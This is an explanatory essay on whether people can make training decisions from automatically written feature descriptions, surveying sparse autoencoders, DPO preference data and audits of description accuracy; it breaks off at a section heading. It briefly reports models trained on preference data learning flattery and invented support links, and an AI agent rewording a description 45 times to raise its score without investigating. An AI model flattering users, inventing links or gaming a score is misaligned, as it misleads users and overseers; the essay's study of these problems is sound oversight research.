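# Can people reliably make training decisions from automatically generated feature descriptions?

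## What the person is asked to decide

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained AI models. Some of its newer tools can examine a dataset before training and list the concepts a model would learn from it, each with a short plain-language description. A person can then decide, for each concept, whether the model may learn it. Nobody seems to have tested how well people carry out this whole process, especially people with no training in machine learning. The evidence comes from studies of the separate steps.

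In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, chief scientist Thomas McGrath gives a small example of the decision. A model trains on text in which someone does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. With enough of this text, the model improves at arithmetic but also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. McGrath broke down the change that one such text would cause in the model into named parts. Some were expected, but others were things nobody had asked for, such as "encouraging and positive language" and "transitional phrases beginning with So". With ordinary training, one has to accept all of these parts or none. McGrath proposes choosing from the list instead, keeping the arithmetic and dropping the pirate speech, and calls this intentional design.

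McGrath concedes that this is a toy case with easier remedies, such as generating sums without the pirate speech. The menu is attractive because it needs no additional data and works on each training example separately.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

The person chooses from a menu of features. A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, often several thousand, and updates that list at each layer. These numbers are the model's internal activity. A feature is a direction or unit in this activity that becomes active on some inputs and that researchers treat as representing a concept.

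For years, it seemed hopeless to look for features in a model's individual neurons, the obvious place to start. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore began to train a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to untangle the model's activity.

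An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes the activity $x$ and computes a longer list $f$, with one number for each feature. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) gives the usual form:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Here $W_{enc}$ and $b_{enc}$ are learned during training, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The decoder then approximates the original activity from the features as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping nearly all entries of $f$ at zero on any one input, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse.

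In a toy example, a model's activity is only two numbers, and an SAE has three features that stand for arithmetic, pirate speech and apology. Their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), and the $b$ terms are zero. When the model does arithmetic in pirate speech, the activity is (2, 1). The encoder takes the dot product of this with each direction and gets 2, 1 and −2, and ReLU turns the −2 into 0. The decoder adds 2 × (1, 0) to 1 × (0, 1) and recovers (2, 1). When the model apologizes, the activity is (−0.6, −0.8) and the encoder gets −0.6, −0.8 and 1. ReLU turns the two negative values into 0, and the decoder recovers (−0.6, −0.8). Two numbers can represent three concepts here because the three do not all occur at once. A real SAE has many thousands of features and rebuilds the activity only approximately.

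The SAE identifies its features only by number. A language model then writes a description of each feature, such as "pirate speech", from passages on which it is active. These descriptions are terse, and a reviewer may have little else to go on. For example, *SparseRM* (2025) lists feature 11930 of Gemma-2-9b-it, an open model from Google, as "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling", and feature 4128 as "WRONG, untrue remarks".

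Once the features are known, McGrath's decomposition is a short calculation. Training uses a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's numbers would most affect its error on the text. For each feature, McGrath took the inner product of the feature's direction and the gradient at each position in the text, which is large when the two line up. He then weighted it by how active the feature was there and averaged over the text. A high score means that training on this text would substantially change the model's use of that feature.

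SAEs may turn out to have been a detour. Cammarata now argues that the field drew the wrong lesson from the cat-and-car neuron and that most neurons in current models make sense on their own. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions fit them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) already pick neurons for safety work partly by their automated descriptions. Using neurons instead of SAE directions would change rather little for the reviewer, who would still have to decide after reading a few words.

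### Preference data and the reward

Most of the practical work concerns a later stage of training, when developers shape the style and behavior of a model that can already write. This stage uses preference data, in which each item consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Dolci, the open preference dataset that Ai2 (2026) built for its Olmo 3 models, has about 260,000 such pairs.

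A common way to train on these pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). It compares the model in training, $\pi$, with a frozen copy from before, $\pi_0$. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how far the model may drift from the copy. At the start the two models are identical, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. So the model moves towards chosen answers and away from rejected ones. The formula contains the two answers and nothing at all about why one of them won.

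People want a menu of features mainly because preference data doesn't show which differences between answers matter. If the chosen answers are more accurate and also happen to have more emojis, DPO rewards the emojis too. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) lists other traits that can be rewarded by accident, which include longer answers, flattery of the user, inappropriate compliance and invented links. People resolve this kind of ambiguity without noticing. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the choice was partly about small classes, not about a preference for names early in the alphabet. The standard statistical model of preferences treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause.

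The other reason is that people can put what they want into words. "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate" contains far more information than a mark against one answer, but conventional training can't use it. McGrath calls this limitation "sucking supervision through a straw", a phrase borrowed from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Feature descriptions offer a way to use such requests because they link words to particular parts of the model.

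Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a working screen for Dolci in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the technical paper behind Goodfire's June post. They ran an SAE over the prompts and both answers, grouped features that tend to be active together, and measured how much more active each group was on chosen answers than on rejected ones. One view starts from a kind of prompt and shows a machine-written summary of that kind, representative prompts, and the concepts that the preference data most strongly favours or disfavours in the answers. Each listed concept is in effect a forecast that training will push answers to such prompts towards that concept or away from it.

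The forecasts are decent. Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after. Forecasts for concepts across the whole dataset explained about 90% of the variation in what changed (R² = 0.9), while forecasts tied to one kind of prompt explained 58%.

They also define precisely what it means to accept or veto an entry. In their account, the reward behind preference training is a sum of scores, one for each concept that distinguishes good answers from bad. Accepting a concept leaves its term in the sum, while vetoing it cancels the term, so that the model gets no extra reward for expressing the concept more often. Developers can cancel a term in several ways, including filtering the data and correcting the reward. Deleting the unwanted direction from the gradient does not work, according to Goodfire's essay, because the model finds another way to express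 the concept.

Neither the process in Goodfire's essay nor its product is designed for lay reviewers. McGrath imagines giving a language model a constitution, a written set of principles, and having it look at each training example and choose what to keep. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, he said that "you" in this process means a language model and that no person would look at every data point. Goodfire has since built the method into Silico, a research platform bought by people who train models. It costs $1,000 a month per user, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

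Someone has to decide what the constitution contains, and most of the people affected by a model's behavior are not engineers. If the options are described in plain English, these people might be able to choose among them.

### What a good decision requires

For a decision to have the effect that the reviewer intends, four things have to hold:

- The description is true of the feature.
- The reviewer understands the description.
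- The reviewer judges rightly whether the concept is wanted.
- The training method removes that concept and little else.

A reviewer can judge a description sensibly and still make the wrong decision about the feature, because the description may be inaccurate. Suppose a feature described as "pirate speech" is active on any non-standard English. A reviewer who vetoes it also votes, without knowing it, against dialogue in Scots or Jamaican Patois.

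A true description can still mislead. *SparseRM* counts the feature described as "WRONG, untrue remarks" among those involved in judging whether a statement is correct, which most people would want to keep. But the description doesn't make clear whether the feature is about making errors or noticing them, so a newcomer might well take it for a tendency to say false things and veto it at once.

Whether a concept is wanted often depends on where it appears. A model should refuse a request for help with a weapon but not ordinary requests for advice, so a reviewer who saw only the overall entry for "refusing to answer" would have to guess whether to accept or veto it. For this reason, Bhalla and colleagues built the view that starts from prompts, which separates refusals on unsafe prompts from refusals on harmless ones.

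Bhalla and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning individual formatting habits, such as using bold type or emojis, and found that most training methods also suppressed the other habits. A veto can also cover too little. Models appear to represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and an SAE may turn these into seven separate features. In the interview, McGrath says that adjusting only Monday and then waiting for Tuesday to come up in the data does little good.

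All four have to hold, so modest error rates add up. If, for example, each held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, only about 66 vetoes in 100 would work as intended. A reviewer will sometimes be right by luck, but it would still be a mistake to judge the whole procedure by its best component.

Vetoing a concept is also riskier than accepting it. Accepting requires no intervention, so wrongly accepting a concept leaves the model as it would have been without any review, whereas a wrong veto does new damage. However, a reviewer who accepts every concept is of no use.

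### Questions of value and questions of fact

Some training decisions are questions of value, such as whether a model should talk like a pirate, and expertise in machine learning does not help answer them. Another example is a cluster of requests in Dolci for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. In these pairs, the chosen answer writes the scene in vivid detail and the rejected answer politely declines. Goodfire calls the cluster very unwelcome, but a reviewer could reasonably find it silly and harmless, and nothing inside the model would prove either of them wrong. On such questions, a lay reviewer may well be the authority on their own wishes, but not necessarily on those of the model's other users.

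Whether the feature really stands for pirate speech and whether blocking it would harm the arithmetic are factual questions about the model. The reviewer can't answer them using good sense and good values, and so depends on the description and whatever evidence is shown next to it on the screen.

A decision that looks like a question of value can depend on a question of fact. Training on Dolci made a model add many more links when users asked for resources on sensitive topics. Goodfire inspected the links by hand and found that almost all of them were invented. Most people would say that a model should offer links to someone in difficulty, so a reviewer with good values and an accurate description, something like "provides links to support resources", would have approved the concept. The reviewer would then have approved a habit of sending distressed people to web pages that do not exist,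 and could not have discovered this by reflection alone.

Sometimes the missing fact is about the subject matter rather than the model. Another cluster in Dolci led the model to praise users for profound-sounding but nonsensical ideas about physics. A person has to recognise the physics as nonsense to see what is wrong with those answers, so a physics teacher who has never trained a model would probably judge them better than a machine-learning engineer who remembers little physics.

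People come closest to deciding a pure question of value when they review a model's guesses about them. In the system that Wojtowicz and colleagues built, a person makes a choice, sees plain-language statements of what the model would infer from it, and affirms or removes each one. Nobody is better placed than that person to say whether they care about privacy. But "Privacy" in this system is also the name of a direction in a language model's numbers. The system fits that direction to another language model's judgements of which options are more private, and the person has to trust that the direction matches its name.

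## How feature descriptions are written and scored

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced the procedure that produces most feature descriptions. GPT-4 described each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model, and then scored its own descriptions. Researchers have since moved from neurons to SAE features and from GPT-4 to cheaper models, but the steps are much the same.

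### Writing the description

The first step is to run a large body of text through the model and record where each feature is active. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). The choice of text affects how many features can be described. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma-2-9b, 15% were never active on this text, so there were no examples to base a description on. On a text collection closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were never active.

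The second step is to pick passages that activate each feature, usually those that activate it most strongly. Paulo and colleagues used 40 passages of 32 tokens each. The explainer, a language model, then reads the passages with the active words marked and briefly describes what they have in common. A 2024 blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, gives an example in which the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". A sensible description would be something like "idioms". Describing a million features this way costs about $200.

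Thirty-two tokens is only a sentence or two. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer text. This limitation matters for preference training, where a trait such as padding may only be visible over a whole answer.

The choice of examples also shapes the description. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the examples that activate a feature most strongly are concise and specific, and fit those examples, but miss much of the feature's other activity. Descriptions written from examples across the whole range of activity cover more but can be too vague to mean much.

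### Scoring the description

A second language model, the scorer, then receives the description and tries to predict where the feature is active. If it predicts well, the description gets a high score.

In simulation scoring, the original method, the scorer guesses how active the feature is on every token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activity. Suppose that on "The rain won't stop" the real values are 0, 0, 0 and 8. A scorer that guesses 0, 0, 0 and 10 gets a perfect correlation of 1, because correlation ignores scale. If it puts the 10 on "rain" instead, the correlation is −0.33. Real scores use many passages. Just over 1,000 of the GPT-2 descriptions reached 0.8, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly.

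Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that need less. In detection scoring, the scorer only predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. EleutherAI mentions a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The table applies detection to two imperfect descriptions of this feature, using ten invented passages and assuming that the scorer follows each description exactly.

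| Passage | Is the feature active? | Scorer's answer given "the word 'stop'" | Scorer's answer given "'stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop now | yes | yes | yes |
| Don't stop the car here | yes | yes | yes |
| The rain won't stop | yes | yes | no |
| They won't stop calling | yes | yes | no |
| My dog won't stop barking | yes | yes | no |
| The bus stop was empty | no | yes | no |
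| Add two cups of flour | no | no | no |
| Profits rose slightly | no | no | no |
| She teaches chemistry in Leeds | no | no | no |
| The bill passed on Tuesday | no | no | no |

A common way to turn these answers into a score is balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's success rates on active and inactive passages. With the broad description, the scorer gets all five active passages right and four of the five inactive ones:

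$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{5}{5}+\tfrac{4}{5}\right)=0.9$$

With the narrow description, it correctly classifies two of the five active passages and all of the inactive ones, for a score of 0.7. Guessing would score 0.5. EleutherAI's real tests used 50 active and 20 inactive passages for each feature.

Fuzzing tests descriptions on individual words. The scorer sees passages with some words marked and says whether the marks are on the words where the feature is active. The scorer should accept "The rain won't stop" with "stop" marked and reject the same sentence with "rain" marked. A description with the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

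Two other tests are embedding scoring and surprisal scoring. Embedding scoring converts the description and the passages into lists of numbers and checks whether the description is closer to the active passages. Surprisal scoring checks whether reading the description makes active passages easier for a language model to predict. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted particular passages, fuzzing scores correlated best with their ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). For surprisal and embedding scoring, the correlations were about 0.3.

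All of these tests concern the text that a model reads. Intervention scoring concerns what it writes. The experimenter turns the feature up artificially, lets the model write, and measures how much likelier the description $z$ seems to a scorer that has read the result:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the feature turned up}) - \log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\right]$$

If the log-probability of the description rises from −12 to −9, the score is 3, meaning the description has become about 20 times as likely. A strong enough intervention can make a model repeat one word forever, which is very easy to describe, so Paulo and colleagues compare only interventions of equal strength.

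### What a high score leaves out

The broad description in the table was wrong but still scored 0.9. Its only error was on an inactive passage that happened to contain the word "stop". Most random passages don't contain that word, so on a typical draw the description would have scored 1.0, the same as the correct one. If all five inactive passages had been like "The bus stop was empty", it would have scored 0.5, no better than guessing. The score therefore depends heavily on which inactive passages the tester picks, and random ones are a weak test. Simulation scoring often leaves out inactive passages altogether, although Paulo and colleagues estimate that a feature is active in fewer than one in 10,000 contexts.

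A description can also score well without fitting the text where a feature is only weakly active, if the explainer and the scorer are both given only the strongest examples. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from top examples became less accurate as activity weakened. This matters to a reviewer because in most of the training text where a feature is active, it will be less active than in the few dozen passages given to the explainer.

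For someone deciding what a model should learn to say, the most serious omission from a feature description is the feature's effect on the model's output. EleutherAI describes a feature in Pythia, a small model, that is active on assorted function words and punctuation. The explainer found no pattern in them, but the feature makes the model more likely to write "she", "her" and "herself". A reviewer worried about gender bias would skip this feature if its description read "function words and punctuation".

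The method has had this problem from the start. OpenAI noted in 2023 that a neuron active on full stops might be preparing a capital letter or counting sentences, and that its descriptions did not show which. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions and found that even neurons with the most confident descriptions had little or no causal effect on the concepts described. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores. Some features that look meaningless from their activating examples are thus easy to describe by their effects, and a pipeline that discards low-scoring features will discard these too.

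None of these automated scores measures whether a person would understand the description. In their survey of the field, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) found that human evaluation is relatively uncommon. They suggest this is partly because researchers have mostly wanted explanations that help experts debug models. A language model can understand a description such as "plural NPs", but a reviewer may not know that NP means noun phrase.

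### Why broad descriptions mislead reviewers

A veto affects more than the reviewer expects when the feature's description is too narrow, as in the earlier example of pirate speech, and less when the description is too broad. For example, someone who vetoed "the word 'stop'" would have acted only on "don't stop" and "won't stop".

Broad descriptions also tend to fit many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examines 722 features that researchers had described by hand. There were only 235 different descriptions, and 82% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The phrase "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features in two models, although the researchers' notes show differences among them. One was active in algebra, for example, and others predicted words like "are" and "were". McCann calculates that someone who had read a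 description would still have to choose among about seven features on average.

The 82% is probably too high for a typical menu. Much of this collection concerns singular and plural forms, where repetition is expected, and machine-written descriptions are often longer, so fewer would match word for word. McCann expects automated descriptions to be worse but has not tested this. A shared description can still score well, because detection measures whether "plural nouns" predicts when a feature is active, and it can do so for all 101 features.

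As a remedy, McCann proposes a discrimination score but has not run the test. For each feature, the tester finds others that are often active on the same text. For each pair, the scorer compares a passage where only the first feature is active with one where only the second is, and judges which passage better fits the description. A description that suits both features equally well scores about 0.5. The test needs roughly 32 times as many calls to the scorer as detection does.

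### Descriptions of what a feature does

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, set out to fill the gap on the output side. They give the explainer a list of words that the feature promotes or suppresses, in place of passages that activate it. They get the list in two ways. One method, VocabProj, takes the feature's direction $v_f$ and applies the matrix $W_U$ that the model itself uses to turn its final activity into a score for every token:

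$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

LayerNorm is a standard rescaling step. The highest and lowest entries of $w$ correspond to the tokens whose scores the feature raises or lowers most. The other method, TokenChange, amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 random snippets and records which tokens' scores change most. Both methods take far less compute than searching a large body of text for activating examples.

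For example, one feature is active on sentences about business and competition, and it pushes the model towards the concept of war. Together, these two facts suggest that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A reviewer who saw only the description "competitive business" or only "war" would misunderstand the feature.

Each description was tested on how well it predicted what activates the feature and how the feature affects the model's output. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five produced more activity on average. In the output test, the feature and two random others were amplified, and a judge had to pick which of the three resulting sets of text matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the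 time. Descriptions written from activating examples generally did better on the input test, and output-centric ones generally did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining all the evidence usually gave the best results on both.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description. For another 23, the two described different but compatible aspects, and for the remaining 13 they had no clear relation. One of those 13 features was described as "mentions of notable locations, organizations, or events" based on its inputs, and as something about self-reflection and purpose based on its outputs. A reviewer could easily accept the first description and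 veto the second without realizing that both describe the same feature.

For simplicity, Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not distinguish in their descriptions between concepts that a feature promotes and concepts that it suppresses. This may be tolerable for steering experiments, but it is a serious problem for a veto, because blocking a feature that suppresses insults has the opposite effect of blocking one that promotes them.

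### Descriptions revised by attempts to refute them

Other methods still use activating examples but involve a harder search for evidence that the description is wrong. Bills and colleagues had already improved their scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and revising the description based on how the neuron responded to them.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, replace random inactive passages with ones that resemble the activating examples but don't activate the feature. The bus stop test in the table is a comparison of this kind. They also break each description into parts, since one feature may respond to several things, and refine it over repeated rounds. They report better descriptions, and the closer comparisons exposed biases in existing methods. Reviewers presumably have more to read as a result. Han,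 Xu and colleagues (2025) use an AI agent called SAGE to propose several descriptions of a feature, design experiments to test them and revise them according to the results.

Trying to refute a description matters most when the description makes a grand claim. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found that SAEs can favor simple patterns that only accompany reasoning, rather than reasoning itself. A reviewer would be very reluctant to veto a feature labeled "careful reasoning", but might have no reason to protect it if it only follows a few stock phrases.

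### Models trained to put directions into words

Some recent methods do without activating examples when they write a description. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, insert a feature's direction into a language model's own activity while the model reads a fixed request for an explanation. The model then writes what the direction means. Its activity $h$ at each of the chosen positions becomes

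$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, $\bar{n}$ is the typical size of the activity there, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

Meng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 to describe features, using up to 48,000 existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. These descriptions vary widely in reliability, so a language model first filtered out the poor ones. Before training, the largest version of Gemma 3 agreed with the Neuronpedia description less than 3% of the time. After training, it agreed for 52.3% of 1,000 new features that met the same standard as the training data, and for 56.1% of 1,000 that met a stricter one. Agreement was highest, at 80.5%, on a set of 200 features that the SAE's training method had prioritized.

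Meng and colleagues state that their agreement figure does not establish that the descriptions are correct. The Neuronpedia descriptions come from activating examples and have all the weaknesses of that method. Sometimes the new description looks better. One feature's Neuronpedia description is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while its SAEVerbalizer description is "forever", the word on which the feature is consistently most active. But a model trained to imitate existing descriptions may also learn their mistakes.

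*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic method that uses two language models and doesn't need existing feature descriptions as training targets. The verbalizer turns a model's internal activity into a few paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor is trained to recover the activity from that text alone. After a warm-up on summaries of what the model is reading, the two are trained together to make the recovered activity match the original. The finished systems account for 60–80% of the variation in the activity. Paraphrasing the verbalizer's text or translating it into French makes the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the text does not seem to depend on a hidden code in its wording.

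The explanations are often wrong in their details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions. Broad themes and points that recur over several neighboring words are more reliable than details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues allow for this when they read the explanations and check them by other means, but a lay reviewer would have to be told to do both.

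Even so, the method has already helped with a training problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The method's explanations suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. But the method describes all of the model's activity at one point in a text, which mixes many features, so it doesn't directly describe each feature separately.

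### One summary for many features

A person can't use a menu with tens of thousands of entries, so reviewers often see a summary of a whole group of features. Bills and colleagues did this from the start. They converted each description into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, grouped descriptions with similar numbers, and asked GPT-4 to name each group (quoted in Willison, 2023). The name therefore summarizes the descriptions in the group. If one of those descriptions is wrong, its feature ends up in the wrong group, and the reviewer sees only a plausible name for the other features.

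Bhalla and colleagues, whose screen for preference data was described earlier, group features that tend to be active together, so a wrong description can't put a feature in the wrong group. But features can be active together without meaning the same thing. For instance, bold type and bullet points may often appear in the same answers. If they are grouped under the summary "structured formatting", a reviewer can't accept one and veto the other.

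A summary of a group of features can be wrong even when each feature's description scores well, so the summary needs its own test. Detection with random passages is worst at catching summaries that are too broad.

SAEVerbalizer suggests a way to summarize a group of directions without going through their separate descriptions. When Meng and colleagues inserted two directions at once, one for "love and enthusiasm" and one for "coffee and its contexts", the model wrote "love of coffee". This is a good short summary, but it would mislead someone deciding what to veto, because vetoing "love of coffee" would act against enthusiasm of every kind and every mention of coffee.

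## How often the descriptions are wrong

Two teams have checked machine-written feature descriptions by hand. In one team's sample, about one feature in nine had both a recognizable meaning and an accurate description. In the other's, about six descriptions in ten were good enough. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in which features the teams examined and what they counted as an error.

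### Two audits by hand

Meng and colleagues carried out the harsher audit before training SAEVerbalizer, to check whether Neuronpedia's descriptions were reliable enough to learn from. They randomly sampled 200 of the roughly 262,000 features in an SAE built for a layer about halfway through Gemma 3 27B, and read the passages that activated each feature most strongly. For 155 of the features, these passages shared no coherent pattern, so no short description could have fitted them. Of the other 45, 22 had an inaccurate description and 23, or 11.5% of the whole sample, had an accurate one.

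With a sample of 200, the true share could plausibly be between 8% and 17%. The split among the 45 matters more to a reviewer, because whoever builds a menu can try to leave out features that seem to have no pattern. Among the features worth showing, about half the descriptions were wrong.

A reviewer can't spot the patternless features from their descriptions alone. Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that the usual pipelines assume every feature has a meaning to describe. An explainer given unrelated passages will usually write a description anyway. Meng and colleagues used a language model to filter their training data and told it to mark down phrases such as "words with subsequent context", which would fit almost any text. They checked 50 of the descriptions that passed by hand and found them generally consistent with the passages, so this kind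 of filter seems to help.

The audit may also reject features that matter. Meng and colleagues looked only at what activates a feature, and some of the 155 may still have a definite effect on the output. The Pythia feature that activates on assorted function words and makes "she" more likely would probably have failed their audit.

The milder figure comes from Parkhamchuk and Payne, who published their audit in 2026 on the forum LessWrong. They took the first 50 features of a much smaller SAE, with about 16,000 features, for Google's Gemma-2-2B. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote the descriptions using EleutherAI's standard pipeline. To pass, a description had to meet five criteria:

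- It covers most of the feature's activity.
- It takes no more than one or two brief sentences.
- It holds up on edge cases and weaker activity.
- It has clear boundaries.
- It mentions any clear effect on the model's output.

Nineteen of the 50 descriptions failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input to a feature that is better understood by its effect on the output. Three were unclear or long-winded, including one that used 89 words to list days of the week and time ranges for a feature about dates and times in formal event announcements. Only two were factually wrong. One read "short substrings", although the feature is active on tokens that end in the letter "u".

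The 38% figure is rough because Parkhamchuk and Payne judged only fifty features, using criteria they had set themselves. Still, their criteria cover much of the first two conditions for a good decision, that the description is true and that the reviewer understands it. If 62% of descriptions pass and the other two conditions are each met 90% of the time, only about half of all vetoes would work as intended.

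### Experts who scored worse than the pipeline

Parkhamchuk and Payne then tried to write better descriptions. They built an AI agent that proposes a description, tests it on new passages, and revises it. The agent can also turn the feature up to see what the model writes. They also asked interpretability researchers to describe features with the tools on Neuronpedia, which allow similar experiments. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the descriptions of the 27 features that all three sources had described.

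| Who wrote the descriptions | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| AI agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Standard pipeline | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The experts had the best overall score on just one of the 27 features. Taken at face value, this means specialists with good tools did only slightly better than guessing on detection, and a non-expert reviewer would be unlikely to correct a bad description.

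Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer is at fault. In their clearest example, the pipeline described a feature as "The phrase 'so far'", and this description scored 97.5% on detection. The feature is also active on "thus far" and "to date", but the expert's description, which included both, scored 59%.

An expert's description of a feature can score lower than an automatic one. One explanation is that a feature's strongest examples often look tidy, but weaker ones make up more than 98% of its activity and are much noisier. An expert who accounts for the weaker examples has to add qualifications, which make the description harder for the scorer to apply. The scorer also gives no credit for describing a feature's effects. One expert worked out that a feature predicts a next word related to applications, and that description scored 55%, while the pipeline's description covered only the input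 and scored 85.5%.

Another expert description, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5%, although manual tests had supported it. A useless description should score about 50%, so this result suggests that the scorer consistently misread the description.

The agent's behavior is another reason for doubt. On one feature, it reworded its description 45 times in pursuit of a 2% gain without investigating the feature further. It rarely used the tool for testing how features affect the output, because the results didn't raise its score. Both the agent and the pipeline did worse than a simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one.

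This is a good reason not to rely on the score, but it doesn't show that the experts' descriptions were better. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged them better by their own criteria, which the experts had tried to meet. A description with too many qualifications for a language model to apply may also be hard for a reviewer to apply.

Some features may have no good short description. The best average score from any source was about 92% for features where a single word accounted for at least half of the activity, but about 77% for features where no word accounted for a tenth. Parkhamchuk and Payne treat this as weak evidence that the limit comes from the SAE's features rather than from the method of describing them.

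### Separate measures for separate errors

A single score can't show in what way a description is wrong. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore measure four things.

Clarity is a test of whether someone could use the description to produce text that activates the feature. A language model writes passages that fit the description, and the test compares the feature's activity on them with its activity on ordinary text. If $p$ is the share of pairs in which the written passage is the more active one, then

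$$\text{clarity} = |2p - 1|$$

Suppose the activity is 9, 4 and 1 on three written passages and 3, 2 and 0 on three ordinary ones. The written passage has the higher activity in seven of the nine possible pairs and the lower activity in two, so clarity is (7 − 2)/9, or 0.56.

Responsiveness applies the same formula to real text. A language model labels passages by whether they express the described concept, and responsiveness measures whether the feature is more active on those that do. Purity uses the same labeled passages to measure whether the feature is strongly active only on passages that express the concept. The passages are ranked from highest to lowest feature activity, and each one that expresses the concept is scored by the share of passages up to and including it that express the concept. Purity is the average of these scores. If the first, second and fourth of four passages express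 the concept, purity is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3, or about 0.92.

Faithfulness concerns the output. The experimenter sets the feature to several different strengths and measures how often the concept appears in what the model writes. With $R_0$ as the share when the feature is off and $R_{max}$ as the highest share at any strength,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{R_{max} - R_0}{1 - R_0}$$

and the score is zero if no setting increases the share. A rise from 10% to 28% gives 0.2.

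One feature in the study is active on the expression "under someone's belt", as in "years of experience under her belt". Its description was "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the description is close to what the feature responds to in real text. Clarity was low because a language model asked to write about belts writes about clothing. A reviewer who read the description would also think the feature was about clothing.

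Puri and colleagues tested about 1,000 random features from the same layer of the same small Gemma model that Parkhamchuk and Payne used. Neuronpedia's descriptions averaged 0.43 for clarity, 0.67 for responsiveness and 0.60 for purity. A clarity of 0.43 means a passage written from the description activates the feature more strongly than an ordinary passage about 72% of the time, where chance is 50%. Better prompts for the explainer raised the averages to 0.57, 0.78 and 0.69.

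Average faithfulness was only about 0.2, and the better prompts barely raised it. This is a problem for vetoes, which are meant to change what a model says. But a low score doesn't prove the description is false. The feature may have little influence on the output by itself, or it may suppress the concept, which this measure can't detect.

Choosing descriptions with high simulation scores wouldn't have solved the problem. Puri and colleagues compared the top 10% by that score with the whole sample for a set of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The top group was only marginally better on clarity and responsiveness, and it was worse on purity.

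### Features that cover only part of a concept

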